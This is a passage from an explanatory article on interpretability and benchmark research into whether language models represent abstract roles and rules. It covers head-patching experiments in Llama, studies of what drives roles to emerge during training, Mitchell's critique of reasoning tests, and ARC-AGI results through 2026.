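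They measured the effect as

effect = (score of "pen" − score of "sky") after the patch − (the same difference) before it

If "sky" led by 4 before the patch and "pen" leads by 1 afterwards, the effect is 1 − (−4) = 5. Patching the first two kinds of head moved the scores towards "pen". Since "sky" is the right answer to both original prompts, the patch must have carried something about the role rather than an answer.

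The researchers also found that removing the most important heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. To do the same damage by removing the least important heads in the same layers, they had to take out almost all of the model's heads. So the model was relying on the most important heads, not just responding to an artificial change.

This is close to the kind of concept that LeCun doubts language models can work with. The model represents a role before it produces a word to fill it, and the role works for any word. The J-lens describes a state in single-token words, and no such word is an obvious name for this kind of role. But the roles aren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head still contain traces of the actual words. Yang and colleagues suggest that these traces might be one reason models reason better about some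 subjects than others, and they note that people do too.

### What makes a model learn roles

Yang and colleagues studied an already trained model. Li and Webb trained small models from scratch on the same kind of pattern to find out when roles appear (*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, November 2026). They averaged the model's states separately over many ABA and ABB examples, then replaced one average with the other and counted how often the model switched to the other pattern's answer.

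The effect of the swap depended mostly on how varied the training data was. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the swap changed 5% of answers at the point where the model had learned the task. With 500 words or more, it changed nearly all of them. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the share of changed answers from 5% to 95% for the 100-word vocabulary.

In another test, each word always had the same role during training. The models got ordinary test questions right, but swapping the role had almost no effect. They had learned which words tend to be A and which tend to be B, and when the researchers reversed these roles, models with a small vocabulary failed. Correct answers to ordinary questions therefore don't show that a model has understood the pattern.

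The design of the network mattered much less. Changing how attention works made little difference, and a network without attention also learned roles, though it needed about twice as much training. The results were similar on a second task, in which a model reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and has to answer "tall". These results suggest that whether a model forms abstract roles depends more on its training data than on how it is built.

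These models only partly resemble Llama. They developed the first kind of head but not the other two, and they applied the rule to new words differently. Li and Webb think that more varied rules might produce the missing heads, but they haven't tested this.

### Mitchell's objection

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has long argued that a good score on a reasoning test doesn't show that a model has the abstract idea the test is about. In 2024 she and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models letter puzzles, such as "if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to?", and then repeated them with a scrambled alphabet written out in the prompt. People did nearly as well with the scrambled alphabet, but the models did much worse.

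Taylor Webb, who co-wrote both studies of roles, and two colleagues replied that the scrambled version also requires counting along a list, which the models were bad at. When GPT-4 could run code to do the counting, it solved these puzzles too. So the models may have had the idea of "the next letter" but failed to apply it. The heads in Llama 3 partly support Webb's side, because they show that a model can have a mechanism for an abstract rule, though not that it will use the mechanism whenever a puzzle requires it.

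Mitchell and other colleagues returned to the question in 2025 with ConceptARC, a set of puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside" and "above". They asked models for both the answer and the rule they had used. On text versions of the puzzles, the best models were about as accurate as people, but their rules relied more often than people's on surface details that happened to work. On image versions, models often stated the right rule but got the answer wrong. Accuracy can therefore overstate or understate a model's grasp of an idea.

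### Abstract puzzles in 2026

ConceptARC is a simpler relative of ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the researcher François Chollet started. In the first two tests of the series, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help much.

Scores on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, have risen quickly. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, and 97.5% on the original version (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The 2026 competition ended in December with a best score of 91.25%, from a program that anyone can run offline (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

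ARC-AGI-3 is harder to pass with a lucky shortcut. It consists of small games with no instructions, and a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (actions a person needed / actions the AI needed)²

On ARC-AGI-3, an AI that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 scores 1%, and using fewer actions than the person earns nothing extra. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and every leading model scored below 1%. Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that let it keep its private reasoning from turn to turn (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In the second set-up, it used fewer actions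 than the median person on 96% of levels.

It now seems clear that language models can solve abstract puzzles they haven't seen before. However, ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. The scores also can't answer Mitchell's question of whether a model uses the same ideas as a person, though a model that relied on accidental details would probably waste many actions in an unfamiliar game.

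In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with entries like "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a plan to change the lengths of coloured parts. The shorthand is abstract because it leaves out everything about the picture except what matters for the next moves. But the notes are written, so they don't show that the model had the idea before putting it into symbols.

Written reasoning has generally been important for these puzzles. As of March 2026, models trained only to predict the next token still did badly on the original ARC-AGI when they did no extra reasoning or training on each puzzle. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the more generous set-up and 35.2% in the standard one, where it surprisingly did better than at the "low" setting. But a game takes many turns, and the model writes something at each one, so even these scores are weak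 evidence of how much of the abstraction fits into a single forward pass.
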